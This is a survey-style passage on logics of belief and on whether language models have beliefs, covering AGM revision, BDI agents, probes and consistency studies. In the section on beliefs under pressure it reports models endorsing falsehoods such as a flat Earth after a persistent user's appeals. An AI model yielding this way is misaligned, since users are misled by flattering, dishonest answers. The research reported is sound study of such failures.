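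The success condition also fails for some sentences about the agent's own beliefs. "The door is closed, and the robot does not believe that it is" is true at w. If the robot accepted this sentence, it would believe that the door is closed, which would make the sentence false. No agent that satisfies D and 4 can believe a sentence of this form. B(p ∧ ¬Bp) implies Bp and B¬Bp, and 4 turns Bp into BBp, which contradicts B¬Bp by D. Yamada shows that this argument depends on introspection, since an agent that satisfies D but not 4 can believe such a sentence.

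A second piece of evidence is harder to handle, because AGM specifies what the agent believes after the technician's report but not how plausible it now finds the remaining worlds. Craig Boutilier's natural revision changes the order as little as possible, moving only the most plausible closed-door world to the top. The new order is "closed, working", "open, working", "open, broken", "closed, broken". If the robot then learns that its sensor is broken, "open, broken" becomes the most plausible world, and the robot believes again that the door is open, although it has no new reason to doubt the technician. A more radical rule moves every closed-door world ahead of every open-door world, so the robot continues to believe that the door is closed. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for repeated revision, but both rules satisfy them.

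Under all these rules, the agent accepts new information without question, which is unwise if it comes from a faulty sensor. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory (1988) uses the numbers themselves to represent how firmly an agent believes something. If the closed-door world has rank 3, a weak report that the door is closed might lower it only to 2, so the robot would still believe that the door is open, but less firmly. After two more such reports it would have no opinion, and after a fourth it would believe that the door is closed.

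Credences have a similar problem with contrary evidence. The usual rule sets the new credence in p, after learning e, to P(p ∧ e)/P(e). If the robot's credence in "the door is closed" is 0 and it then learns that the door is closed, the rule requires dividing by zero. A credence of 0.001 avoids this, much as it helps to keep the closed-door world in the ranking.

AGM also keeps the problem of logical omniscience, because its belief sets contain all their consequences. A program has to store a finite list of beliefs, and how they are divided into entries can affect how the program revises them. Suppose one robot stores "the door is open" and "the light is on" as two entries, while another stores "the door is open and the light is on" as one. The two lists have the same consequences, so AGM treats the robots alike. But if each robot learns that the light is off and deletes only the entries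 that conflict with this, the first still believes that the door is open, while the second no longer has a belief about the door.

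## Beliefs written into programs and beliefs ascribed to language models

The two robots just described store their beliefs in a list that their designers can read. A language model has no such list, and nobody has entered "the door is open" anywhere in it. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone asking whether its beliefs satisfy an axiom therefore has to decide first what to count as a belief.

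### Belief, desire and intention

The best-known way to write beliefs into a program is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. It goes back to the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who has settled on a plan stops weighing the alternatives and starts working out how to carry it out. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this in 1990. In their theory, an agent with an intention keeps pursuing it until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. They used KD45 as the logic of belief.

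Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, kept KD45 for belief but gave intention equal status, with its own accessibility relation. Each possible world is a tree with a single past and many possible futures, and the agent's choices help determine which branch becomes actual. One relation picks out the worlds consistent with the agent's beliefs, a second those consistent with its goals, and a third those consistent with its intentions. Goals and intentions obey K and D but not the introspection axioms.

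Separate relations for belief and intention allow an agent to expect a side effect without intending it. For example, a robot can intend to open a door and believe that this will make the corridor cold, without intending to make the corridor cold. In Rao and Georgeff's models, the worlds that fit the robot's intentions can include some that its beliefs rule out, where the door opens and the corridor stays warm.

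A BDI program repeats a short cycle. Suppose a robot delivering a parcel believes that the door on its route is open and intends to drive through it.

1. Perceive: the camera reports that the door is closed.
2. Update: the program deletes "the door is open" from its belief base and adds "the door is closed".
3. Deliberate: the robot drops its intention to drive straight through. It keeps the intention to deliver the parcel, because it does not believe that delivery has become impossible.
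4. Plan: it searches a library of plans for one whose conditions match its beliefs, and finds "if a door is closed but not locked, push it".
5. Act: it pushes the door, and the cycle starts again.

Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) as the informational, motivational and deliberative states of an agent. Software such as Jadex, an engine for running BDI agents, lets programmers use these three notions directly.

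Such a program satisfies the axioms only as far as its designer makes it. If a single variable holds the state of the door, the robot cannot store both "open" and "closed", so D holds for the door. If the camera and the map each add their own entries, the entries may conflict and D can fail. K fails whenever the program does not draw an inference. Introspection is easy to add with a rule for queries. The program searches its belief base for a sentence, then reports that it believes the sentence if the search succeeds and that it does not if the search fails. This works even for sentences that have never come up, the cases that made axiom 5 doubtful for human believers.

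### Planning around what others believe

A robot that works with people may need to change what they believe as well as where things are. Suppose a door is closed, and neither the technician nor her supervisor has an opinion about whether it is. The robot's goal is for the technician, but not the supervisor, to believe the door is closed. An announcement over the loudspeaker would fail, but a private message to the technician would work.

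To find this out, a planner has to compute what each action does to a Kripke model. The standard method treats an action as a small model of its own, made of possible events. Here the events are "the robot sends the message", which can happen only if the door is closed, and "nothing happens". The technician can tell them apart, but the supervisor is sure that nothing happened. Each new world pairs an old world with an event that could happen there, which gives three worlds:

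- the door is closed and the robot sent the message (the actual world);
- the door is closed and nothing happened;
- the door is open and nothing happened.

In the actual world, the technician considers only that world possible, so she believes that the door is closed. The supervisor considers the other two possible, so he still has no opinion and wrongly believes that she has none either.

The number of worlds can grow with every action. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Andersen proved in 2011 that with several agents and unrestricted nesting of beliefs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Practical planners therefore limit the nesting or represent beliefs in ways that take less computation.

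Designers can also check a finished program with a model checker, a tool that explores every state the program can reach and tests a formula in each. A designer might test whether the robot always believes that the door is open when it starts to drive through. If the formula fails, the checker returns the sequence of events that led to the failure. A program with 20 yes-or-no variables has at most about a million states, and each further variable doubles that maximum. The result also depends on the designer's model of the surroundings. If that model leaves out people who shut doors, the checker will miss the failures they cause.

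The designer must also decide how the checker interprets B. The checker can look the sentence up in the belief base, or it can count as possible for the robot every reachable state in which the robot's memory is the same. The second method gives an equivalence relation, so axiom T holds (whatever the robot believes is true) and B expresses knowledge. A designer who wants to find false beliefs therefore needs the first method, or a ranking of states by plausibility.

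### Stories seen from inside

Nested beliefs also come up in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In a typical story, Alice puts a key in a box and leaves, and Bob then moves the key to a drawer. Alice still believes the key is in the box. But if she secretly watched through the window, she knows it is in the drawer, while Bob believes that she believes it is in the box.

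In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) answer such questions with a method called RecToM. A language model first turns the story into a list of events, and ordinary code works out the state of the world after each one. To build Bob's perspective, RecToM removes whatever Bob could not observe. It fills each gap with the previous state, assuming that people keep their beliefs until they observe something that changes them. To find what Bob believes about Alice's beliefs, it builds Alice's perspective from Bob's instead of from the full story. Bob's perspective does not include Alice at the window, so the answer is the box.

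Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting notion of belief satisfies KD45. "Alice believes p" is true in a perspective when p is true in the perspective built from it for Alice. K holds because ordinary logic applies within a perspective. Axioms 4 and 5 hold because Alice has already observed everything left in her perspective, so building it a second time changes nothing.

D holds because of a closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from a state counts as false. If p is not true in Alice's perspective, ¬p is, so she believes either p or ¬p for every p, which KD45 does not require. A character who has never seen the key believes of each place that the key is not there. RecToM therefore cannot represent an agent like the robot with belief state {w, v}, which had no opinion about the door.

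The method does very well on benchmarks. Lei and colleagues tested it on 400 questions from Hi-ToM and 324 from FanToM. Hi-ToM contains stories in which people enter and leave rooms while others move objects, and the questions used have up to four levels of nesting and 15 possible answers each. FanToM contains conversations that people join and leave. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the method and for the best of three other prompting methods.

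| Language model | Hi-ToM, best other method | Hi-ToM, RecToM | FanToM, best other method | FanToM, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.25 | 100 | 93.21 | 97.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.25 | 98.5 | 85.49 | 91.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.75 | 100 | 86.11 | 89.81 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.75 | 99.5 | 77.78 | 86.11 |

When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5.4 correctly answered every Hi-ToM question without nesting, but only 60% of those with two levels. Most of RecToM's advantage seems to come from writing the states down. Removing the explicit states lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM by 4.25 to 11.25 points, whereas letting the language model apply the update rule itself lowered it by at most 1.5 points. RecToM uses about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for step-by-step reasoning.

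Its remaining errors arise mainly before the logic is applied. In FanToM, for example, the language model sometimes treats someone who heard only the end of a conversation as knowing what came before. The KD45 proof does not cover such mistakes, because it takes judgements about who observed what as given. The benchmarks also specify rules for what characters can observe, which would be missing in an open-ended situation.

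### Degrees of belief, and a procedure that draws conclusions

RecToM's characters are certain of everything they believe. Feng and Lakemeyer (2024), in *Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing*, combine KD45 with probability for several agents. They write B(p : 0.8) for "the agent believes p to degree 0.8". Each agent has a separate operator, and the degrees obey the laws of probability. Beliefs of degree 1 obey KD45. They also avoid the problem of the 100 doors, where a robot violated K by believing whatever it found at least 95% likely. This is because when sentences each have probability 1, their conjunction does too. However, a credence of 0.99 no longer counts as full belief.

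Feng and Lakemeyer's logic can also express that certain sentences are all an agent believes, up to a chosen depth of nesting. If the robot believes only that the door is open, then it has no belief about the light. Ordinary KD45 cannot derive this, although a designer who can read the whole belief base would know it.

Axioms of belief can also apply to a procedure for drawing conclusions. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, studied how researchers compare training algorithms. The outcome of a comparison can depend on hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. In one experiment with an image classifier, simpler algorithms outperformed a popular one called Adam when it kept its default settings, but the difference disappeared when Cooper and colleagues also tuned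 one of those settings.

They model the researcher as one of Smullyan's type 1 reasoners with axiom D added, so that Bp means "the researcher concludes p". Neither experiment violates D on its own, since each supports a single conclusion. The contradiction appears only when one considers what other searches could have shown. Cooper and colleagues therefore add an operator ◇ₜ, where ◇ₜq means that someone with a time budget t could reliably bring q about by choosing which settings to search, rerunning experiments and discarding results. Their further axiom is:

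> ¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

If the researcher can be led to p within the budget, it must not also be possible to lead them to ¬p within that budget.

A more sceptical researcher can meet this condition by concluding p only if the original researcher would conclude p and nobody could have led the original researcher to ¬p within the budget. If someone could lead the sceptic to p, then nobody could have led the original researcher to ¬p. Nobody could lead the sceptic to ¬p either, because the sceptic concludes ¬p only when the original researcher would.

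Checking every possible search is impractical, so Cooper and colleagues propose a version that splits the results of a random search into groups and accepts only what every group supports. In their experiment, they relaxed this to a vote among 10,000 random samples of the results. About 79% of the samples contradicted the claim that the simplest algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, outperforms Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would therefore reject the claim, while one who required 80% would conclude nothing. The method protects against conclusions that depend on an arbitrary choice of search, but its conclusions can still be false.

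### What could count as a language model's belief

In all these systems, someone has specified where to find the beliefs, but in a language model there are at least four places they might be. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can serve as an example.

- An answer: the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the sentence is true. Answers are easy to collect, but they can change with the wording, and a model told to play someone who is bad at geography may output "no".
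- A token probability: the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 as the next token, which one could treat as its credence. But this number also depends on phrasing. After "The capital of Australia is", some of the probability goes to words such as "a" and "located", which imply no other capital.
- A probe reading: a probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and outputs, for example, "true" or "false". It does not depend on what the model outputs, but it may have picked up some property other than truth.
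- A disposition: the model answers, bets and gives advice across many contexts as if the sentence were true. One odd prompt matters less here, but someone has to decide which contexts count.

These candidates can conflict. A model might output a falsehood that a user wants to hear while a probe still classifies the statement as false, so the same model could pass a consistency test on one measure and fail it on another.

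Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, favour looking for beliefs inside the model. Researchers can find out which of two claims a person considers more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter its activations, which they can hardly do with a person's brain activity. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal representation as belief-like.

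The first is accuracy, meaning that the representation should usually be right about things the model has had every chance to learn. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would similarly assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Accuracy alone is too weak, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth in any usable set of test sentences. *Still no lie detector for language models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added.

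Coherence requires beliefs to be consistent, or credences to obey the laws of probability, at least approximately. The method should give the same reading for a sentence and its paraphrase, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for sentences containing "and", "or" and "not". Coherence can be tested without knowing the facts. For example, the credences that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to about 1, whichever is true. But many things other than belief are coherent, including the set of sentences true in another possible world.

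Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output, so that altering the representation changes the output.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Shifting the large models' activations along the direction found by a probe reliably changed their behaviour, and probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects.

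### Is a coherence test circular?

If beliefs must be coherent, a test for contradictions seems unable to find contradictory beliefs. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for "the door is open" and 0.6 for "the door is closed". The model's credences may be incoherent, the probe may be measuring badly, or there may be no credences to measure. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a belief can exist only as part of a largely coherent system. If coherence had to be perfect, the third explanation would always be correct.

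Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this because their standard comes in degrees. People are coherent enough to have beliefs and still contradict themselves, and a model could do the same. A subtler circularity remains when researchers choose a measure for its coherence and then report that coherence as a finding. For example, some unsupervised probes are trained to give a sentence and its negation credences that add up to 1. Their success at this on the training sentences is little evidence about the model. Coherent credences for conjunctions, which were not used in training, would be more informative.

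A better procedure is to identify the measure by its accuracy and use, then test its coherence on new kinds of sentence. If it fails, the fault could lie in the model or only in the probe, and the model's behaviour can help to show which. If the model also recommends bets at these odds on both "open" and "closed", the incoherence is probably in the model and not just in the probe.

### One number behind sixteen responses

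Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a disposition. They asked whether a single number inferred from some of a model's responses predicts its other responses. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder justifies this approach by arguing that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful if its behaviour is coherent enough for us to infer what it will do.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts, using three to ask how likely the event was and 13 to ask for a yes-or-no decision.

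Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least a third. In the second, a missed case was twice as bad as an unnecessary test. The third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. At credence z, the bet gains 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1 points on average, which is positive when z is above 1/3. An agent that maximises expected value would therefore switch from no to yes at the same credence in all three.

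Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief in each case by a hidden number z between 0 and 1. They assume that the stated probability varies randomly around z, and that for each decision

> logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). The constants α and β can differ from one prompt to another but are the same for every case. Since β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the test would be too easy, because a single real number can encode any set of responses.

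They then inferred z in new cases from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers to the probability questions. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate for a type of decision and a subject not used to fit the constants. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

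In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were more sensitive to framing, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief, but not in a form that matches the probabilities they state.

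The cases themselves might explain these results. An old patient with diabetes looks more at risk than a healthy young one, so any sensible set of responses would rise and fall together. Smolin and Wilder partly addressed this objection by having two models reason about the same case several times, then asking each resulting instance for a probability. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation within a case. Responses that followed the same reasoning also usually predicted one another better than responses that followed different reasoning about the same case. So the hidden number depends on the reasoning as well as the case, and some beliefs seem to belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

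### Beliefs under pressure

These experiments did not test whether a model keeps a belief when someone argues against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs so central that a model would keep them even when it could not answer an objection. They chose five propositions: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. A persistent user appealed to friendship and trust, raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but gave no evidence against the proposition itself.

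Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, running each model five times on each proposition. Every model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one run. The earlier models typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the later ones resisted appeals to friendship but eventually yielded to arguments about the limits of their knowledge.

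This result shows that the failures can occur but not how often, because a single failure in five runs was enough to count. The study did not test people on the same script. The models may also have been going along with the user, although Sokol and colleagues did not count explicitly hypothetical answers. The models' behaviour differs from AGM revision, which requires an agent to accept new information about the world. The user supplied no such information, and the models gave up well-supported claims because they could not refute a general argument for doubt.

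A belief may also be fragile because of other possibilities the agent has not ruled out. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is less secure than its belief about Paris. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures this with an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who requires a belief to stay probable given anything the agent does not disbelieve.

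The 100 doors example shows how demanding Leitgeb's standard is. With credence 0.99 that each door is open, the robot has credence of about 0.941 that the first six are all open. This is below its threshold of 0.95, so it neither believes that all six are open nor disbelieves that at least one is closed. Given that at least one is closed, its credence that door 1 is open falls to about 0.83, which is also below the threshold, so by Leitgeb's standard it did not believe that door 1 was open even when its credence was 0.99.

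Dies and colleagues replace this strict requirement with a proportion. They consider the other statements x that the model does not disbelieve, and define the stability of a belief p as the share of these statements for which the probability of p given x stays above the threshold for belief. To estimate this share, they trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, and applied the same approach to sentences of the form "Given x, p". They tested 12 models, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

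Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. At most 0.21% of pairs of statements met all the conditions for exact coherence, but meeting them would typically have required changing each probability by only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), the model's confidence changed more on average for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. The exact stability scores also depend on the probe and on how it estimates conditional probabilities. Stability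 is not good in itself, since a false belief that survives all counterevidence would score highly.

### The case against ascribing beliefs

Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan argue that a basic language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model could similarly come to represent which sentences are true because this improves its predictions. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may fail their standards for belief.

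Replacing the word "belief" with another term does not settle the dispute over whether language models have beliefs. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical dialogue, a speaker replaces talk of beliefs with "belief-like representation", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability representations", and the audience objects each time. When one listener complains that a model's numbers may not behave like real probabilities, the speaker answers that the probabilities people give often don't either.

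Sceptics have a better argument against purely behavioural tests. Suppose a program uses a simple statistical formula to estimate a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, blood pressure and a few other facts, then compares the result with a fixed threshold for each decision. That single number would predict all the program's decisions, so the program would do better on Smolin and Wilder's test than any language model. Few people would say that the formula believes the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

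One can reply that belief requires more than this, such as the coherence across logical combinations that Herrmann and Levinstein demand. The formula assigns a number to one proposition per patient. It cannot assess "the patient is ill and the test will miss it", or draw a conclusion from "if she is ill, her brother is at risk". A language model can respond to all of these sentences, so its responses can contradict one another.

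## Checking a language model's stated beliefs for contradictions

An experimenter can test an axiom of belief on a language model by asking questions whose answers must be consistent with each other to satisfy the axiom. To test axiom D, the experimenter asks about a claim and its negation; to test K, about some premises and a conclusion that follows from them; and to test the introspection axioms, about what the model believes. The experimenter does not need to know which claims are true, so the tests also work on questions that nobody can answer yet. They test only stated beliefs, not whether the model has any beliefs behind its statements.

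### A claim and its negation

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a door is open, and "yes" when asked whether it is not open. If each "yes" states a belief, the model violates D. Two "no" answers are harder to interpret. If "no" means "I believe this is false", the model also violates D. If it means only "I do not believe this", the model may have no opinion about the door, which D allows.

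Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this test on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 of the items, the model had to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applies and, in a separate request, whether it does not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. For Qwen, they obtained the probability of "yes" both from the token probabilities at the start of its answer and by asking it to write the probability down. In the table, a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes". The last column shows how far, on average, the two probabilities in a pair were from adding up to 1.

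| System | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Mean distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 31 | 1 | 0.064 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 4 | 196 | 0.293 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 47 | 10 | 0.122 |

When Qwen gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, that answer is nearly always "no" under one method and usually "yes" under the other, although the weights and the questions are the same. A failed test is therefore evidence about the model and the method together, not the model alone. If a contradiction appears under only one method, that method may be the cause.

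Uncertainty alone does not explain the 196 double rejections, because an agent's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1 however unsure it is. For the label "entailment", Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "applies" and 0.42 for "does not apply". Li and colleagues also tested a wording without "not", asking whether one of the other two labels applies, which means the same thing. The average shortfall from 1 was larger with this wording (0.33, compared with 0.26), so the word "not" does not explain it.

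An experimenter also has to rule out noise and sensitivity to wording. Noise is easy to measure by repeating each question. For Jev, it would produce an average distance of only 0.013, about a fifth of what Li and colleagues observed. Wording is a bigger problem, because Jev's probabilities for "not this label" and "one of the other two" differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its failure on negation. Some of that failure may therefore come from the change in wording rather than in meaning.

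A paraphrase test can serve as a control for a negation test, because a paraphrase changes only the wording. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used both tests on forecasting questions drawn from news stories. gpt-4o-mini failed 43% of the negation checks and 27% of the paraphrase checks, and its average violation was nearly three times as large for negation (0.036 against 0.013). Wording therefore accounts for some of this model's contradictions, but negation adds more.

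### Premises and conclusions

A test of K asks about p, about "if p, then q", and about q. If a model accepts the first two and rejects q, it violates K, though its credences may still be coherent. Coherence requires only that

> P(q) ≥ P(p) + P(p → q) − 1.

A coherent agent with a credence of 0.9 in each of two premises can have a credence as low as 0.8 in the conclusion. If it answers "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.85, it will then accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The example of the 100 doors raises the same problem on a larger scale. An experimenter can avoid it by comparing credences directly, or by using inferences from a single premise, where the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premise.

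Li and colleagues included single-premise checks of this kind. The label "entailment" means that the first statement entails the second, so the second should get at least as high a probability. The premise got a probability more than 0.05 higher than the conclusion in 8.4% of checks for Jev and in 14.5% for Qwen's token probabilities. These failures are rarer than those on negation, but the test is also more lenient. If a premise gets 0.2, its conclusion can get any probability of at least 0.2, whereas if a claim gets 0.2, its negation must get exactly 0.8.

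A model can also pass a consistency check without making any inference, if it learned the premise and the conclusion separately. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's belief is more robust when the model also knows related facts. The study collected 2,000 facts and about eight related questions for each, covering prerequisites, logical implications and associated topics. Its score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers each related question correctly.

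In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Repeating a question would not have revealed this weakness, but the neighbourhood score gave some indication of it. In the main experiment, on four models, pressure from other agents lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points for the 35% of facts with the highest scores, and by 23 to 29 points for the 35% with the lowest.

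The score measures whether answers are correct, not whether they agree with one another. A model with consistent but false beliefs about a mathematician's career would score zero. The result therefore shows that well-informed beliefs are more robust, which is a weaker finding than showing that consistent beliefs are. It is also not obvious that a model should always resist changing its beliefs, since testimony from several independent witnesses is normally a reason to reconsider.

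### Questions about the model's own beliefs

Axioms 4 and 5 are easy to test by questioning a model, but the results are hard to interpret. Under axiom 4, a model that answers "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" should also answer "yes" to "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" Under axiom 5, a model that has no view about a claim should answer that it does not believe the claim.

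A developer may have trained the model to deny that it has beliefs. The model will then answer "yes" to the question about Canberra and "no" to the question about its belief. These answers appear to violate axiom 4, but the model would give the second answer for any claim, because it was trained to respond that way to the word "believe".

A model can also pass the test of axiom 4 without examining itself. The British philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that people who are asked whether they think there will be a third world war consider the world rather than their own minds. A model that similarly treats "Do you believe that p?" as "Is p true?" will pass for every p. A more demanding test would be to ask the model to predict how it will answer a question in a new conversation, and then to ask it the question there.

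Philosophers have studied the clash between a claim and a denial of belief in it since 1942, when the British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". This is called Moore's paradox, because the sentence can be true: it may be raining without the speaker believing it. In KD45 an agent cannot believe such a sentence (p ∧ ¬Bp) about itself, just as the robot could not accept that the door was closed and that it did not believe this. Believing p gives BBp by axiom 4, and believing ¬Bp is B¬Bp, but these two beliefs are inconsistent by axiom D.

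Moore also discussed the form "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't", or p ∧ B¬p. If an agent believes this, then Bp and BB¬p both hold. From Bp, D gives ¬B¬p, and axiom 5 then gives B¬B¬p, which contradicts BB¬p. Axiom 4 also leads to a contradiction, because the agent would believe that it believes both p and ¬p, while also believing that it never believes both. Either introspection axiom therefore rules out this second form, but ruling out the first form requires axiom 4.

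The derivation is about believing the sentence, while Moore's puzzle is about saying it. The two are usually linked by the idea that someone who sincerely asserts p presents themselves as believing p. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this link, using only the first form of the paradox. They took 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay", or a flat contradiction, "but it isn't". They told twelve models that a speaker called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense.

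Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, the contradiction least often and Moore's sentence somewhere in between, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentence did not generally raise acceptance. Zheng and colleagues then had Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and add her own comment, so she was no longer asserting that the gate was closed. Acceptance of the same words rose by an average of 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it, compared with 15 and 6 points for the harmless sentence. The models therefore respond to what the speaker is doing as well as to the form of the sentence.

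The models do not seem to work this out from the speaker's state of mind, though. Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations that differed in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and her reason for speaking. They asked each model how likely she was to say the sentence in each situation and, separately, which situations were likely given that she had said it. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but believes the opposite. Most models judged that she would not say Moore's sentence in that situation, but accepted the same situation as an explanation of why she had said it. With reasoning turned on, models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out, depending on the model family.

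Many models also named the paradox in their written reasoning. More than 89% of the reasoning traces from Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences. The study's questions are about Robin's beliefs, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still violate axiom 4 when asked about its own beliefs.

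### When the user is wrong

A model that treats "Do you believe that p?" as "Is p true?" makes no visible errors about its own beliefs, but it does when asked about a user's false belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, the user writes "I believe that p" and then asks "Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is always yes, whether p is true or false.

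The published version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models confirmed 95% of false beliefs held by a third person, such as Mary, but only 62.6% of the user's own. The newer models had the relevant facts, since they judged 91.5% of false statements correctly when asked directly whether the statements were true, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2025).

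In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When asked what fraction the user believes people use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth. Zou says the team also found such inconsistencies in models designed for reasoning. NDTV's *Stanford Study Claims AI Chatbots Struggle To Distinguish Between Beliefs And Facts* quotes the paper's conclusion that most of the models studied lack a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth, as axiom T states.

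Those 24 models are now old, and the study used only the verb "believe" for this task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten open-weight models, some of them newer, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. They measured the gap between the models' accuracy on true and on false statements:

| The user's words | Gap in percentage points |
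|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that …" | +50 |
| "I am certain that …" | +49 |
| "I believe that …" | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt that …" | −14 |

The negative gap for doubt fits the idea that models answer whether a statement is true rather than whether the user doubts it. If the statement is true, a model that checks facts will tend to deny that the user doubts it, even though the user has just said so. In the five largest models, accuracy on false statements stayed at 73% or more when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

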